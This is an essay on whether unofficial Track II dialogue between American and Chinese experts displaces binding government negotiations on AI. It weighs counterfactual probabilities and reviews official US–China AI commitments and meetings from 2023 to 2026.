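# Whether binding US–China AI negotiations are available for unofficial dialogue to displace

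## What are binding AI talks, and what is unofficial dialogue accused of displacing?

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems. For several years, Americans and Chinese who do not speak for their governments have met to discuss how to keep those systems from causing a disaster. Most are scholars, scientists, company staff or former officials. Diplomats call this kind of unofficial dialogue Track II diplomacy.

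Some people suspect that unofficial dialogue does harm by taking the place of harder negotiations, in which the US and Chinese governments would accept legal limits on what they build or how they use it. This displacement worry assumes that the governments would otherwise negotiate, or would start sooner, which is much less obvious than it sounds.

### The tracks

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term "Track Two" in the early 1980s for a practice that already existed, according to *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), an essay by Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa. Track One is ordinary diplomacy between people who represent states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that runs unofficial dialogues of its own, describes Track Two as a channel between non-governmental experts, without direct government involvement. In Track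 1.5 meetings, serving officials join outside experts in an unofficial capacity, so they can try out an idea that their government has not proposed, as the US Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* explains.

The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted a Track 1.5 meeting of about 40 people in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026), participants included staff of Chinese government departments and, on the American side, people from strategic and business circles. AI was one of several topics, along with healthcare and food security.

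Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, distinguishes Track II dialogue from a back channel, though the USIP primer conflates them. In its account, the people in a back channel meet quietly, but their governments send them and tell them what to say. A back channel can therefore carry an offer from one government to the other, which a Track II meeting cannot do, however well connected its participants are.

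### Who meets whom about AI

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cites this figure in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, an article published shortly before the two presidents' September 2026 summit. A few of the dialogues are well documented.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS (2026). Brookings (2025) describes fairly stable teams of experts who meet in third countries and met online during the pandemic. Early on, the teams found that they defined basic terms differently, so they wrote a joint glossary and published it in August 2024.

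A second series, which took up AI around 2018, met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the meeting in unusual detail. The American participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In one exercise, participants imagined that a "Green-Land" weapon had killed a "Blue-Land" pilot because an algorithm failed. They concluded that in a tense relationship nobody would believe it was an accident, and that nobody could prove it was without extensive earlier work on safety standards. The group then moved on to draft standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards.

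The International Dialogues on AI Safety are multinational, and most participants are computer scientists. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The scientists do not treat their statements as a replacement for government action. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) records that in Venice they proposed international emergency preparedness agreements. In London they asked states to commit to coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They also have some access to senior Chinese officials, to whom they presented their proposed red lines during the Beijing meeting. According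 to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials were enthusiastic.

Few participants are computer scientists, though. According to an article in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, most people in the AI dialogues come from foreign policy or the military, and few come from industry. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average than Americans do, and think this may limit what the Chinese participants can say. "Unofficial" therefore probably means somewhat different things for the two delegations.

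### From an exchange of views to a treaty

Governments that do talk to each other officially can commit themselves to very different degrees. In rising order of commitment:

1. They exchange views. Officials explain their positions and go home. The first US–China intergovernmental meeting on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, was of this sort. It produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).
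2. They set up a channel for incidents, a direct line on which one side can warn the other that something has gone badly wrong. Washington and Beijing agreed on one for AI in September 2026. Such a line works only if somebody picks up. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, Kimmel recalls, the US defence secretary tried the existing military line and the Chinese side did not connect the call.
3. They make a political commitment, which is a public promise by governments or leaders that creates no legal obligation. In 2015 the two countries promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage.
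4. They sign a memorandum of understanding, a written text that usually goes into more detail about who will do what. The two defence ministries signed a pair of these in 2014, about notice of major military activities and about encounters at sea and in the air.
5. They conclude a binding agreement, under which each side owes the other something in international law.

Governments need not take these steps in order, and most subjects never reach the last one. "Official dialogue" here means talks between governments that exchange views and need not aim at any agreement, such as the channel the two governments set up in 2026 (Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, Beijing the China-US AI Dialogue). "Binding talks" means talks between governments that aim at the fifth step. Because the definition depends on the aim, a treaty negotiation that collapses still counts as binding talks,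 and a series of cordial official meetings without that aim does not, however long it continues.

### What makes an agreement binding

An agreement between states is binding under international law if they intended it to create legal obligations. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever the parties call it. Lawyers generally take the quoted phrase to require this intent.

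A document's title does not determine its legal status, so a memorandum of understanding, or even the minutes of a meeting, may or may not be binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's minister said that he had never meant to conclude a treaty. The court found that the text set out commitments both governments had accepted, and it did not let the minister's later account override that text. Intent to be bound is therefore judged from the document and its circumstances. Drafters use "shall" to signal an obligation and "intends to" to suggest there is none, and many texts state that they are not legally binding.

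Some agreements are hard to classify as binding or non-binding, and the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, is still working on how to tell the two apart. Forteau (2025) proposed six draft conclusions in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*. According to AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body of Asian and African states, they cover bindingness and express statements of intent, among other things. In June 2026 the Commission's drafting committee put forward five draft conclusions, which Fife (2026) introduced. According to ICLRC, a Russian law research centre, the aim is to help states distinguish the two types of agreement and leave the non-binding ones non-binding.

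A leaders' statement after a summit is usually clearly non-binding. Often there is no common text, and each government publishes its own account, such as a White House fact sheet. Even a joint statement tends to say that the leaders "affirmed" or "discussed" something, which is not the language states use when they intend to bind themselves. Leaders could bind their countries in such a document, but the wording would have to show that intent.

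A binding agreement is also not necessarily enforceable. Kimmel calls the 2015 hacking promise short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on the "intent" behind a theft and neither side trusted the other to judge that. The promise lacked verification, meaning ways for one party to check that the other is keeping the agreement, and putting the same words in a treaty would not have fixed that. Legal form does give the injured side a formal claim when the other breaks the deal, and it creates a commitment that does not lapse when a leader leaves office.

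### The displacement worry

Unofficial dialogue suits a government that wants to look responsible about AI without giving anything up. The government can let well-connected people attend, learn how the other side thinks, and praise the closing statement without taking on any obligation. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, says in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over what comes out of Track II (unofficial) dialogue. He considers this an advantage because it lets people explore ideas safely, though the critic sees it as the main fault of such talks.

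The critic can also argue that news of the meetings may persuade the public that the two countries are dealing with the problem, which would ease the pressure for stronger action. On this view, the few people who understand both AI and the other country spend time on conferences that they could spend preparing a negotiating position. If governments do eventually negotiate, they may start from the soft wording that unofficial participants found easy to accept. These effects would make binding talks less likely, later or weaker.

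The argument that unofficial US–China dialogue on AI displaces binding negotiations is serious, but no published critic appears to have made exactly that argument. There are only scattered, related complaints.

George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, came closest to accusing Track II in general of displacing official talks. In a foreword that Jones quotes in Global Brief, Shultz recalled a concern that Track II "would get in the way of our official diplomatic efforts" and confuse others about the US position. More than once, he had the State Department tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with some initiative. But Shultz was worried about interference with diplomacy already under way, while the displacement worry is about negotiations that never begin. Jones replies that Track II participants do not represent the state and should not try to, that critics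 often object to the wrong kind of Track II at the wrong moment, and that Shultz warmed to the practice after leaving office. This answers the worry about interference well enough, but it doesn't address the case of a government that is content to leave the talking to unofficial participants.

For AI, the closest statement is Kimmel's warning about official talks. Kimmel says both governments may want to talk but do nothing, and that one motive could be to "stall the development of binding instruments". Unofficial meetings could presumably serve the same purpose, but Kimmel does not say so and in fact wants governments to get closer to the Track II meetings.

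Researchers who have studied the risks of these dialogues focus on harms other than displacement. Guest and colleagues name three: participants may come away more excited about powerful AI than worried by it, safety-minded people may lose influence because they appear to associate with a rival, and technical know-how may spread. They hope that dialogues will be a stepping stone towards treaties. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, concentrate on leaks of know-how and of information about each country's AI capabilities, and briefly mention a complaint among US policymakers that America has to make concessions just to get China to talk. The omission of displacement is only weak evidence against it, because these authors favour dialogue and one of them, Fynn Heide, now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

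Displacement is a worry only if a binding agreement would be worth having, a premise that some writers reject or play down. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes talks and voluntary norms but wants the US side to avoid binding commitments "at all costs". A 2026 Carnegie Endowment analysis rates agreement between the two countries on AI safety measures as far less important than both of them getting better at safety.

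### The reply that there is nothing to displace

One reply to critics of unofficial dialogue is that it cannot displace binding talks because neither government was going to hold any. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that the prevailing assumption is that cooperation with Beijing on the risks of frontier AI is impossible. Kimmel is more hopeful about talks but still thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term.

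Unofficial talks between Israelis and Palestinians offer a parallel. In The Forward's *Time To Hang Up My Track (II) Shoes*, Yossi Alpher, an Israeli analyst and veteran of such talks, complained after Hamas won the 2006 Palestinian elections that the meetings were in danger of becoming "pathetic and pointless". Organisers carried on as if there were still a Palestinian leadership able to negotiate. Alpher thought this wasted time and self-respect, but held that Track II "generally is not harmful". That is roughly what one would expect him to say if he believed there were no official negotiations left to displace.

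The reply applies only to binding talks, since Washington and Beijing plainly do talk about AI in 2026. Binding talks may be unlikely but still possible, so the reply also depends on how low their probability must be before the worry stops mattering. Because a negotiation needs two willing governments, good evidence that either one would refuse is enough to establish that binding talks are unlikely.

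## Does the worry fail if neither government would negotiate anyway?

Unofficial dialogue can displace only the talks that would have happened without it, which puts a ceiling on the harm. Let B stand for "binding talks begin within five years" and D for "unofficial dialogue continues". The harm is then

P(B without D) − P(B with D)

Unofficial dialogue can't reduce the chance of binding talks by more than the chance that they would have started without it, because a probability can't fall below zero. If that baseline chance is 2%, dialogue can reduce it by at most 2 percentage points.

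The harm depends on how likely binding talks would be without the dialogue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dialogue cuts that chance by a quarter. A 2% chance would fall by half a percentage point, to 1.5%, while a 20% chance would fall by 5 points, to 15%. The harm is ten times as large in the second case, although the proportional effect is the same.

*Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, illustrates this kind of comparison with a road accident. A bystander pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. The bystander appears to have saved a life but has made things worse, because the paramedics would have revived the victim without the injury. If no paramedics had been coming, the same clumsy first aid would have been a rescue. People who answer the displacement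 worry by saying that neither government would negotiate are claiming that unofficial dialogue is in this second situation, with no binding negotiations to displace.

Guest and colleagues use similar reasoning about one harm that does worry them, the spread of technical know-how. They think safety dialogues add little to it because a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish a paper or speak at a conference. They don't extend this reasoning to official talks.

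### Getting the comparison right

The critic's comparison depends on why the dialogue stops. If Beijing forbade its scientists to attend, the ban would suggest that relations had soured, and binding talks would look less likely for reasons unrelated to the meetings' effects. The critic needs a comparison in which funders lose interest, all the meetings end and everything else stays the same. If only one of a dozen series closed, the others would continue and probably attract some of its participants, so a critic of any single dialogue can claim only a smaller harm.

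The displacement worry also covers talks that start later or are less ambitious because of dialogue, which B doesn't measure. If dialogue delays the start of talks from the second year to the fourth, the chance that they begin within five years is unchanged, though two years is a long time in AI. But dialogue can only delay or weaken talks that would otherwise have happened. With a 2% baseline, there is a 2% chance that talks would have started in those five years and so could be prevented, delayed or weakened.

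No published forecast gives the baseline chance. Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, have put the chance of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9%. Another forecast, in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, put the chance that both countries would be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. These forecasts are for agreements, and governments can start talks without reaching one. The forecasters were also predicting a world in which unofficial dialogue continues, so their figures are closer to P(B with D) than to the baseline. Still, none of the figures is close to zero, and the chance is higher over a longer period, so a critic who cares about the next ten years has more reason to worry than one who cares about the next five.

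### Two things "unavailable" could mean

The claim that binding talks are unavailable may mean that their chance is near zero whatever anyone does. In that case, unofficial dialogue can't displace them, but it can't prepare the governments for them either, which is its usual defence. A defender can't consistently tell critics that nothing could make the governments negotiate while telling funders that the meetings make negotiation more likely.

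Yossi Alpher complained in The Forward that unofficial meetings with Palestinians were unproductive once Israelis had no viable partner for peace.

Dialogue could still be worth having if neither government would negotiate, because some of its benefits don't depend on a treaty. Guest and colleagues suggest that a public statement by experts from both countries could help keep each side from skipping safety measures because it assumes the other will. Christian Ruhl describes a more dramatic case in *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a report for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. A former US policymaker told Ruhl that the Chinese side first raised this fear through unofficial dialogues, that it reached the Pentagon from there,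 and that American defence leaders then called their counterparts to say no attack was coming. If that account is right, the dialogues were useful for reasons unrelated to binding negotiations.

The chance of binding negotiations probably isn't fixed, however. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations while preparing to destroy each other. This suggests that such rivals can sometimes be persuaded to cooperate, though it doesn't make a US–China agreement on AI likely.

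So "unavailable" more plausibly means that the chance of negotiations is low but movable. Displacement is then small today because there is little to displace, while preparation and delay both remain possible. A low baseline also limits the possible loss much more than the possible gain. If the chance is 2%, dialogue can lower it by at most 2 points, so a gain of just over 2 points would outweigh the worst that displacement could do. This doesn't show that dialogue would produce any gain.

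### If dialogue can prepare talks, it can also delay them

Peter Jones describes in Global Brief how unofficial meetings, known as Track Two, help official ones. Participants carry ideas home to people in government, and sometimes join the government themselves. Jones thinks Track Two probably did not cause the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but is sure it helped prepare for it. Some of the official negotiators, and some of the people in their capitals, had taken part in the unofficial talks and understood the other side's concerns.

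Ruhl calls this kind of help a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outside experts do some of a government's work for it. One example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Negotiators were deadlocked over how to tell a secret nuclear test from an earthquake, and the Soviets disliked the American proposal to send inspectors. Participants in the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, proposed sealed seismic detectors instead. The governments did not use the detectors, but two senior American officials credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

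The governments in the test ban example were already negotiating. Help from unofficial experts makes negotiation easier for a government that wants to negotiate, but it doesn't make a government want to. The test ban is therefore good evidence that these experts can help willing governments, but much weaker evidence that they can change the minds of unwilling ones.

If a few dozen well-connected people can move two governments towards a treaty, they might also move them away from one through the same mechanisms. A government that gets ideas from dialogues may put off hiring people to develop its own. Ruhl expects dialogues to train more people who understand both AI governance and US–China relations, but dialogues also take time from the few who already do. And participants who can persuade officials to try a new approach can also persuade them that the problem is already being dealt with.

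Some supporters of Track II accept something like this. Founders Pledge, which has funded or recommended funding for several US–China AI dialogues, warns that badly run ones can "short-circuit track 1 diplomacy". It recommends that organisers keep their governments informed. Shultz, in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, blames the damage on projects that tried to do more than they usefully could. Both points, like Jones's reply to Shultz, deal with meddling but not with a government that is glad to leave the work to others.

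The historical record probably overstates how often unofficial dialogue prepares the way for official negotiations compared with how often it delays them. When dialogue helps to produce a treaty, participants write memoirs and their organisations take some of the credit. Ruhl warns that self-promotion makes some of these claims hard to assess. When negotiations never begin, historians have no treaty whose causes they can trace. But governments often fail to act without any outside influence, so a critic should not attribute much of their inaction to unofficial dialogue.

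### Refusals with dialogue in the background

Most of the evidence that the two governments don't want binding talks comes from years in which Americans and Chinese were already meeting unofficially about AI. The Brookings–Tsinghua series began in 2019, well before the governments held their first official meeting on AI. The refusals are therefore direct evidence only about how likely binding talks are with dialogue, P(B with D). The reply that there is nothing to displace depends on how likely they would be without it, P(B without D), and a determined critic can say that the governments are unwilling partly because dialogue has made refusing comfortable.

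This objection is logically correct, and nobody can answer it with a controlled comparison, because there is no second pair of superpowers without unofficial dialogue. 80,000 Hours describes a case where such a comparison was possible. Scared Straight, an American programme, seemed to make children less likely to commit crimes, but evaluators with a control group found that crime had fallen faster among children who did not take part, so the programme was making things worse.

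But the objection holds only if dialogue has a very large effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of binding talks is 2% with dialogue running. If dialogue has removed a quarter of the original chance, the baseline was about 2.7%. If it has removed half, the baseline was 4%. For the baseline to have been 20%, dialogue must have removed nine-tenths of it, which seems unlikely for meetings that most people in either government have probably never heard of. Dialogue would also have to be what prevents the talks. If Washington would refuse for its own reasons, it doesn't matter whether the meetings have made Beijing less keen, and vice versa.

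The governments' reasons for refusing to negotiate matter more than the refusal itself. A government that wants to stay ahead, or that sees no way to check what its rival is doing, would still have that reason to refuse if all unofficial meetings stopped.

Outside experts influence governments' views, however, and some of them advise against binding talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the 2026 AI dialogue to be a modest exchange of technical practices and say that the parties "should not aim at a binding treaty". They are arguing against Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to pursue agreements that place some constraints on both countries' AI. If officials follow MacCarthy and Schonander's advice, outside experts are partly responsible for the unwillingness to negotiate. But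 this is published advice about an official channel, and it would exist without any Track II meetings. McGuire's position also shows that not all experts advise against binding talks.

Simple correlations don't help much either. Guest and colleagues focused on the United States and China partly because relations are so strained that cooperation is less likely to emerge "by default". If organisers generally seek out difficult relationships, unofficial dialogue and official refusal will appear together even when neither causes the other. Ruhl cites one of the few quantitative studies, in which Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation in conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial tracks supported it. Ruhl considers this weak evidence that dialogue helps, because of selection effects. Unofficial mediators might, for instance, be drawn to conflicts that were already easier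 to settle.

### Talks that open after a shock

A government that flatly refuses binding talks today may reconsider after a serious AI accident or a change of leader. The baseline covers five years, so it has to include these possibilities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of such an opening within five years, that no binding talks will start without one, and that talks have a 40% chance of following if one comes. The overall chance of talks is then 30% of 40%, or 12%. Dialogue could raise or lower the 40%.

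| What dialogue has done before the opening | Chance of talks once an opening comes | Chance of talks within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | 40% | 12% |
| Relieved the pressure to negotiate | 30% | 9% |
| Prepared the ground | 50% | 15% |

So both governments can sincerely refuse to negotiate today while the baseline is 12%, and a current refusal doesn't prove that there is nothing to displace. The harm in the example is 3 points, which is small but six times the half-point loss calculated earlier for a 2% baseline. The possible gain is also 3 points, and the arithmetic doesn't favour either outcome.

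Track II theory is relevant to the hopeful row of the table. Jones observes that ideas from unofficial dialogue have the most influence at the rare moments when officials are looking for new approaches. He disagrees with those who conclude that dialogue before a "ripe" moment is wasted effort, because the people and ideas it produces help make a moment ripe. Ruhl similarly sees dialogue as a hedge. If a president who favours talks loses an election, unofficial participants can keep working through the next term, so official diplomacy doesn't have to start from nothing when the politics change back.

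Ruhl's historical example of this is suggestive but not conclusive. Henry Kissinger attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s and learned through them that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. He became national security adviser in 1969 and later helped bring one about. But Ruhl does not credit Pugwash, because Kissinger might have had the idea anyway, and any national security adviser of the time might have seen the opportunity.

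The scenario in the gloomier row has had less attention, but it isn't hard to imagine. After an accident, leaders want to be seen to act within days. They could announce a negotiation, which would be slow and might fail, or take the easier option of promising to expand an existing, respected scientific dialogue. Without the dialogue, they wouldn't have that option, but it's unclear whether they would then negotiate or find another easy option.

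Dialogue might also change the chance that an opening comes at all. Suppose that scientists learn enough from one another to prevent some accidents, and that the chance of an opening falls from 30% to 25% as a result. The chance of talks then falls from 12% to 10%. By the definition of harm used so far, dialogue has done 2 percentage points of damage. But no sensible critic would object to this drop, since it happened only because dialogue prevented some of the disasters that would have frightened the governments into talking.

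### Small chances and large stakes

Even half a percentage point could matter if binding limits on AI would prevent a catastrophe, since people insure their houses against fires less likely than that.

Because the stakes are so high, a low baseline chance of talks isn't enough by itself to dismiss the worry. But talks could start and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. If half of all binding talks led to an agreement, and half of those agreements worked, lowering the chance of talks by half a percentage point would lower the chance of a working agreement by an eighth of a percentage point. That might still matter a great deal. But high stakes also magnify the possible gains from dialogue, which weakens the critic's argument. Raising the chance of talks from 12% to 15% would do as much good as lowering it to 9% would do harm. The benefits that need no treaty, such as the reported warning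 in 2020, also grow with the stakes.

Founders Pledge says that a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. This is trivial compared with the good or harm dialogue could do, so cost doesn't decide whether the meetings are worthwhile. The high stakes make it more important to find out whether dialogue helps or hurts, but they aren't evidence either way.

### What evidence would settle the premise?

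The most useful evidence would be a government's own record of why it refused. If officials turned down binding talks because they expected to lose an advantage or could not verify compliance, they would probably have refused without unofficial dialogue too. If they wrote that the scientists were already handling the matter, or shelved a negotiating proposal because a Track II series covered the same issues, the critic would have a strong case. Firm reasons of the first kind from just one government would be enough to answer the critic, if they looked likely to last five years.

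An interruption in unofficial dialogue would also provide evidence, if it happened for reasons unrelated to US–China relations. For example, a large funder might change its priorities, and several dialogue series might close at once. If the governments then began to prepare for binding talks, that would be evidence for displacement, and if they did nothing, it would be evidence against it, though a single case could not prove much either way. Forecasters could also estimate the chance of binding talks twice, first assuming that unofficial dialogue continues and then assuming that its funding disappears. The difference would at least be a direct estimate of the harm.

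If a government still refuses binding talks after a serious scare, when workable proposals are available, that is much stronger evidence that binding talks were unlikely anyway than a refusal when nothing is pressing. The internal records that would explain such a choice usually stay closed for decades, and the Chinese ones may never open. For now, the evidence is mainly what the two governments have accepted and rejected, and the reasons they have given in public.

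## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI since 2023?

Since 2023 the two governments have made a few promises about AI, agreed to set up a warning line, and held two or possibly three official meetings on AI below the presidential level. Nothing in the public record suggests that any of this is legally binding. The table places each item on a scale from an exchange of views to a binding agreement.

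| Date | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Both sign the Bletchley Declaration | Political commitment |
| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that their officials should talk about AI | Promise to exchange views |
| March and July 2024 | Each co-sponsors the other's UN resolution on AI | Political commitment |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Exchange of views |
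| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to intergovernmental talks | Promise to exchange views |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators discuss AI in New York | Exchange of views |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on the 2026 AI dialogue and the incident channel | Exchange of views, plus a channel still to be built |
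| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agree that humans must be involved in major military operations | Political commitment, if Beijing confirms it |

### Bletchley and the promise to talk

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and resolved to study the risks together and keep meeting. Each country remained free to choose its own policies, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the promise.

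The shared position didn't last long. China took part in the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but didn't sign the ministers' statement. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the statement and the United States refused.

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco two weeks after the Bletchley summit and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. The two governments also cooperated a little at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both were General Assembly resolutions, which are only recommendations on subjects like this.

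### Why the Geneva talks stalled

The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and ended without a decision or a joint statement. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that this happened because the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI." The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese government sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips.

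The known makeup of the delegations mostly fits this account. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science ministry, industry ministry, internet regulator and economic planning agency took part in supporting roles. So the Chinese delegation, though led by a diplomat, probably included people who knew the technology.

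Geopolitechs also suggests that Beijing chose diplomats because it saw the talks, like earlier climate talks, as one way to steady the relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. After the talks, Chinese officials complained publicly about American restrictions on their AI industry, and the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China.

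Singer says the American side rejected any deal of "chips for safety" in 2024, meaning looser export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and argues that it should do so again. If Singer is right, Beijing wanted a concession that Washington wouldn't make, and the two sides would have disagreed over chips whether or not scientists were meeting unofficially. The Geneva talks are therefore modest evidence against the worry that unofficial dialogue displaces binding negotiations. However, the talks were never meant to produce a binding agreement, and Singer, who convenes unofficial US–China dialogues, is not a neutral source.

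### Human control over nuclear weapons

The clearest promise in the record came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The two governments used almost the same words, which usually means officials agreed on the wording in advance. But the commitment was only political, with no signed treaty or provision for verification.

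The promise is also narrow. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so each side can still use AI in the systems that inform that decision, such as those that detect incoming missiles. A president who ordered a launch because AI software mistook a flock of birds for an attack would have kept the promise. According to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and would prefer agreed red lines and more detailed controls.

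The promise added little to Washington's existing commitments, because the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one in 2022. It was more of a step for Beijing, which two months before Lima had declined to endorse a multilateral document on military AI that contained a broader passage about human control of nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether the Geneva dialogue helped bring about the Lima statement. The newsletter AI Safety China says that the dialogue "produced" it, while Singer says that Geneva failed to deliver meaningful progress. They could both be right, since a disappointing meeting can still show officials which subject is worth pursuing, but the order of the two events isn't enough to show that Geneva led to the statement.

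### More than two years without a meeting

Both governments expected a second round of talks. Chinese officials said in August 2024 that it would take place at an appropriate time, but it hadn't happened when Biden left office. A former official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) urged the incoming Trump team to resume the dialogue, but said "they didn't seem particularly interested in it." The official attributed this to the team's more laissez-faire view of AI. The next official meeting on AI took place two years and four months after Geneva.

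During this gap, both governments declined to endorse the same declaration on military AI. It came from a series of conferences called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Their record there is more mixed than talk of joint abstentions suggests:

- In The Hague in February 2023, both endorsed a non-binding call to action.
- In Seoul in September 2024, the United States joined about 60 countries in endorsing a "blueprint for action". China did not. This was the document with the broader nuclear passage.
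- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The United States and China have both abstained at only one of these summits, the most recent, in A Coruña. That declaration wasn't binding either, but refusing it doesn't quite prove that the two governments would never accept a treaty. A government may reject a text drafted by dozens of countries and still accept a promise from its main rival, as China did in 2024.

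### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The announcement contained no agenda. According to The Wire China, American media had reported three planned topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, but neither government confirmed the list.

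US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the more ambitious account. According to AI Safety China, he ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to start.

The change in who was responsible perhaps mattered more than the delay. Diplomats and security officials had handled the first talks, in Geneva. Around the time of the Beijing summit, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted reports that the trade negotiators on both sides were now coordinating AI. They thought this made practical sense because the trade teams met often and had a stable channel, but they expected the AI talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

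On 20 September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic and trade talks. The teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Neither article names any technical experts who took part or describes what the teams discussed.

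It's not obvious whether the new arrangement is better than the old one. He Lifeng and Bessent have much more authority than the officials who went to Geneva, and they can settle things quickly. But they also negotiate over tariffs and other trade disputes, so they could treat AI safety as something to exchange for trade concessions, or give it less time than trade.

### Two texts from Washington

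Xi's state visit to the United States followed, from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House issued a fact sheet with two AI items, and Beijing published its own list of eight outcomes, which Caixin covers in *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026).

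The two accounts are similar. The American wording below is from the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | Artificial intelligence |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
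| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
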